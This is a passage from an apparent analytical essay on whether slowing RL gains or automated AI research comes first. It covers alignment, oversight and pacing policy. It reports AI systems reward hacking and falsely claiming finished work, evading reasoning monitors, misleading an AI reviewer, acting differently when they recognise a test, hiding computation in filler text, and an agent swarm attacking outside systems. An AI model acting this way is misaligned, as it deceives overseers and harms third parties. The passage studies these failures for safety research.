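A flattening at the start of 2027 would delay two of the forecasts by 14 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's range. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a year or two is not enough. He doubts that researchers are that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the work, and expects that making the risk very small would take many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good operations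 and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Amodei's estimate is therefore plausible if alignment is mostly careful engineering, but much less so if it needs scientific advances that nobody can schedule.

Institutions would also have more time, though perhaps too little to finish new rules. Amodei describes political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the United States took about 8 months to pass a law on corporate accounts after the Enron scandal, and about 15 months to pass one on banking after the financial crisis. The commenter estimates that an enforceable rule takes four to six years from the start of the process, because a new agency needs money, staff and a long consultation. On those figures, 14 to 18 months is enough to pass a law but not to write the rules under it.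 A law that placed duties directly on companies could take effect sooner.

### Oversight and the cost of running strong models

A slowdown in RL gains might also make models easier to oversee. RL rewards whatever passes the check, so it can teach a model to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites companies' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can catch some of this. But OpenAI writes in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

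None of these results isolates the effect of RL, so the claim that slower growth in RL would help is an inference. The benefit would probably be modest, because RL compute would still grow along with total compute. Each new model could get more RL than the last, and the pressure towards reward hacking would still rise, but more slowly.

If developers relied more on inference scaling, that would change which systems regulators need to watch. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws on frontier AI largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, and that the shift to reasoning at inference time undermined this assumption.

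A regulator can measure the compute in a training run before anyone uses the model. But a model that looks harmless in a test that uses little compute may be dangerous when a user uses a thousand times more on each task. This suggests that safety tests would need to use as much compute as a determined attacker could buy, and that regulators might have to monitor large users of chips as well as developers.

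Inference scaling also limits who can run the strongest systems. If one GPT generation's gain takes 1,000 times more compute per answer, as Ord estimates, chips that could normally run a million copies of a model could run only a thousand with the extra compute. Fewer copies are easier to supervise, and someone who stole the model would need a lot of chips to use it fully. But governments, large companies and AI developers would control most of the strongest systems. These effects would not last, because costs fall a thousandfold in roughly three to six years at the rates that Ord and Epoch AI estimate.

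### What could end the slow period

If RL brought smaller gains, developers would look for other methods, and some could be harder to oversee. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) describes research on models that reason in internal numbers instead of words, or do hidden computation while writing meaningless filler. Lermen worries that automated researchers would adopt such methods because they are efficient. Human researchers who had run out of gains from RL would presumably be tempted too. Much of what alignment researchers had learned by reading models' reasoning could then no longer apply.

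A breakthrough might also arrive after companies had bought many more chips. Lermen cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued through a two-year plateau, capacity would grow about elevenfold:

2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 11

A new method that completed the automation of AI research could then run on eleven times as many chips as were available at the start of the plateau. Those chips could run more automated researchers and more experiments, and companies would already have agents to write the code and monitor the training runs. Kokotajlo expects something similar if automation comes late. Applying this to the end of an RL plateau is an inference, and the jump could be smaller because companies would have used the extra chips during the plateau to find many of the easier improvements, leaving fewer for the automated researchers.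 Disappointing gains might also discourage investors from paying for so many chips.

A plateau would therefore probably be safer if chip growth also slowed than if companies kept buying chips while they waited for a new method.

### What automated alignment research has achieved

The main argument for automation first is that AI could also do alignment research. Anthropic tested part of this idea in August 2026 by giving agents ten known alignment failures to fix (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests).

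Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They reviewed the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests, using the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

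The program combined the shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool that audits a model's behaviour in simulated conversations, and found improvements on almost every failure. But the agents did not eliminate the failures. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

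For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, which took the agents an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved general ability scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

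The study is better evidence that agents can search many possible fixes cheaply. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPUs, while the human researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues suggest having people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which suggests they need little guidance when a test can score their work within an hour or so.

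The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they reran an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve their plans. The researchers caught these attempts and did not report any of the methods as a success. However, they say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it raised the model's score in a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. This is closer to what automated alignment would require, since each generation would have to help align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit score that the researchers reported. The study also didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive RL on other tasks, which matters if automation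 comes first, because developers would still be scaling up RL.

### Alignment work without a reliable score

All of this covers alignment work that a program can score. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry more about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is unreliable. One such task is deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next model is safe. They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong answer even if no AI deliberately sabotaged the research.

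One reason is that evidence from similar agents may contain the same mistakes. Suppose that ten papers each conclude that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, and that each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong about once in ten million cases. If all ten relied on the same theory of model behaviour, and that theory had a 5% chance of being false, they could all be wrong about one time in twenty. The numbers are invented, but the example follows Bowkis and colleagues' argument.

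Training on human feedback could make such errors harder to find, because it rewards research that looks right to reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that RL on a growing number of checkable tasks would teach agents to judge this kind of evidence. Later results expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but people might discover a mistake in alignment research only after a company had deployed a dangerous system.

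Lermen argues that automation will therefore speed up capability research more than alignment research. A model can't fake a high score on a hard mathematics test, but it can behave well on a safety test just because it recognises that it is being tested. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, tools that examine the model's internal processing detected signs of this recognition in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

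People would also struggle to read what the agents wrote. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Other AI systems could summarise the work, but people would then need to know that those systems were aligned.

Chen and colleagues share part of this concern. They worry that alignment might improve more slowly than capability, because they expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, which would make each fix slow to test. In 48 hours, an agent can complete up to 96 half-hour training runs but only one two-day trial. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

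On present evidence, it would be safer for the gains from RL to flatten before full automation. Agents can already speed up alignment work that is easy to score, so that benefit does not require full automation. Automating first would be safer only if AI also sped up hard-to-check alignment work at least as much as capability research, which no study has shown.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has already slowed down RL on purpose. In July 2026, a swarm of its agents attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. RL compute fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the remaining compute for RL experiments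 on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

On 7 August, early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to restrict it to more secure research systems. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. If A and B were the two allocations at the start of that week, then

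0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore went from roughly a quarter of the RL compute in OpenAI's analysis to about a tenth, but the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving some of their work to other models, and reports that they found new uses for the compute they could no longer use on Astra. Restricting one class of models therefore doesn't necessarily slow RL across a company. The earlier shutdown did reduce total RL compute, probably because it affected systems that many projects shared.

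The figures do not show how long the restriction delayed Astra, because they measure GPU allocation rather than progress. The delay could have been considerable if researchers learned nothing useful for Astra from their work on other models, but it was much smaller if they could later apply the same methods and training problems to Astra. One week of data from one company is not enough to tell which happened, and the figures also omit compute outside the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed.

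If the gains from RL slow down naturally, companies might make a similar substitution, since they can move compute to pretraining, inference or the search for new methods. This conclusion is inferred, but it is a reason not to count the whole delay in RL as extra time for alignment.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across all leading companies, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

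Anthropic took further steps in November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. It also postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures model.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI R&D | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
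|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland generously assumed that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. He estimates that the pretraining delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect.

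Amodei's "extra year or two" is therefore 6 to 12 times the delay to full automation that his recommended waiting period would cause. If the gains from RL flatten, that might provide more time than any of these measures. But deliberate delays can also help by freeing people for safety work. Amodei says the six-week delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

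Longer delays would need more cooperation. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that an earlier Anthropic proposal was a genuine call to slow down. By inference, a flattening of the gains from reinforcement learning has the advantage of needing no agreement and affecting every company that uses the same methods, but any company that finds a better method can end it, even a careless one.

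### Steps that help in either order

Several proposals would be useful whichever comes first. Amodei, for example, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Lifland supports making this mandatory. If the gains from RL slowed first, these evaluators could report which new methods a company was adopting and whether people could still follow the models' reasoning. If automation came first, they could check whether people still understood and controlled the research.

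In his November essay, Amodei also calls for companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and Lifland agrees. Early assessments matter for automated research because a model can help build its successor before its own release. They also matter if inference is expensive, since companies may be the first to run their own models at full strength.

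Lifland would rather see companies' AI R&D compute limited than particular models blocked until their safety improves. OpenAI's figures support him on one point, because a limit on total research compute would still cover work that moved from a restricted model to another one. If the gains from reinforcement learning flatten, such a limit could also make a later breakthrough less abrupt. OpenAI suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with compute that new controls free up.

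Researchers can also work on oversight before they know which order will occur. Lermen recommends tracking whether training keeps models' reasoning readable, and OpenAI wants ways to audit models without relying on that reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. They also suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects, so researchers can compare the agents' judgements with known results. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of models, so people can build tests in advance.

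Governments could also start early, because rules take a long time to make. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's larger plan relies on an international agreement. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement.

Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, while Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable.
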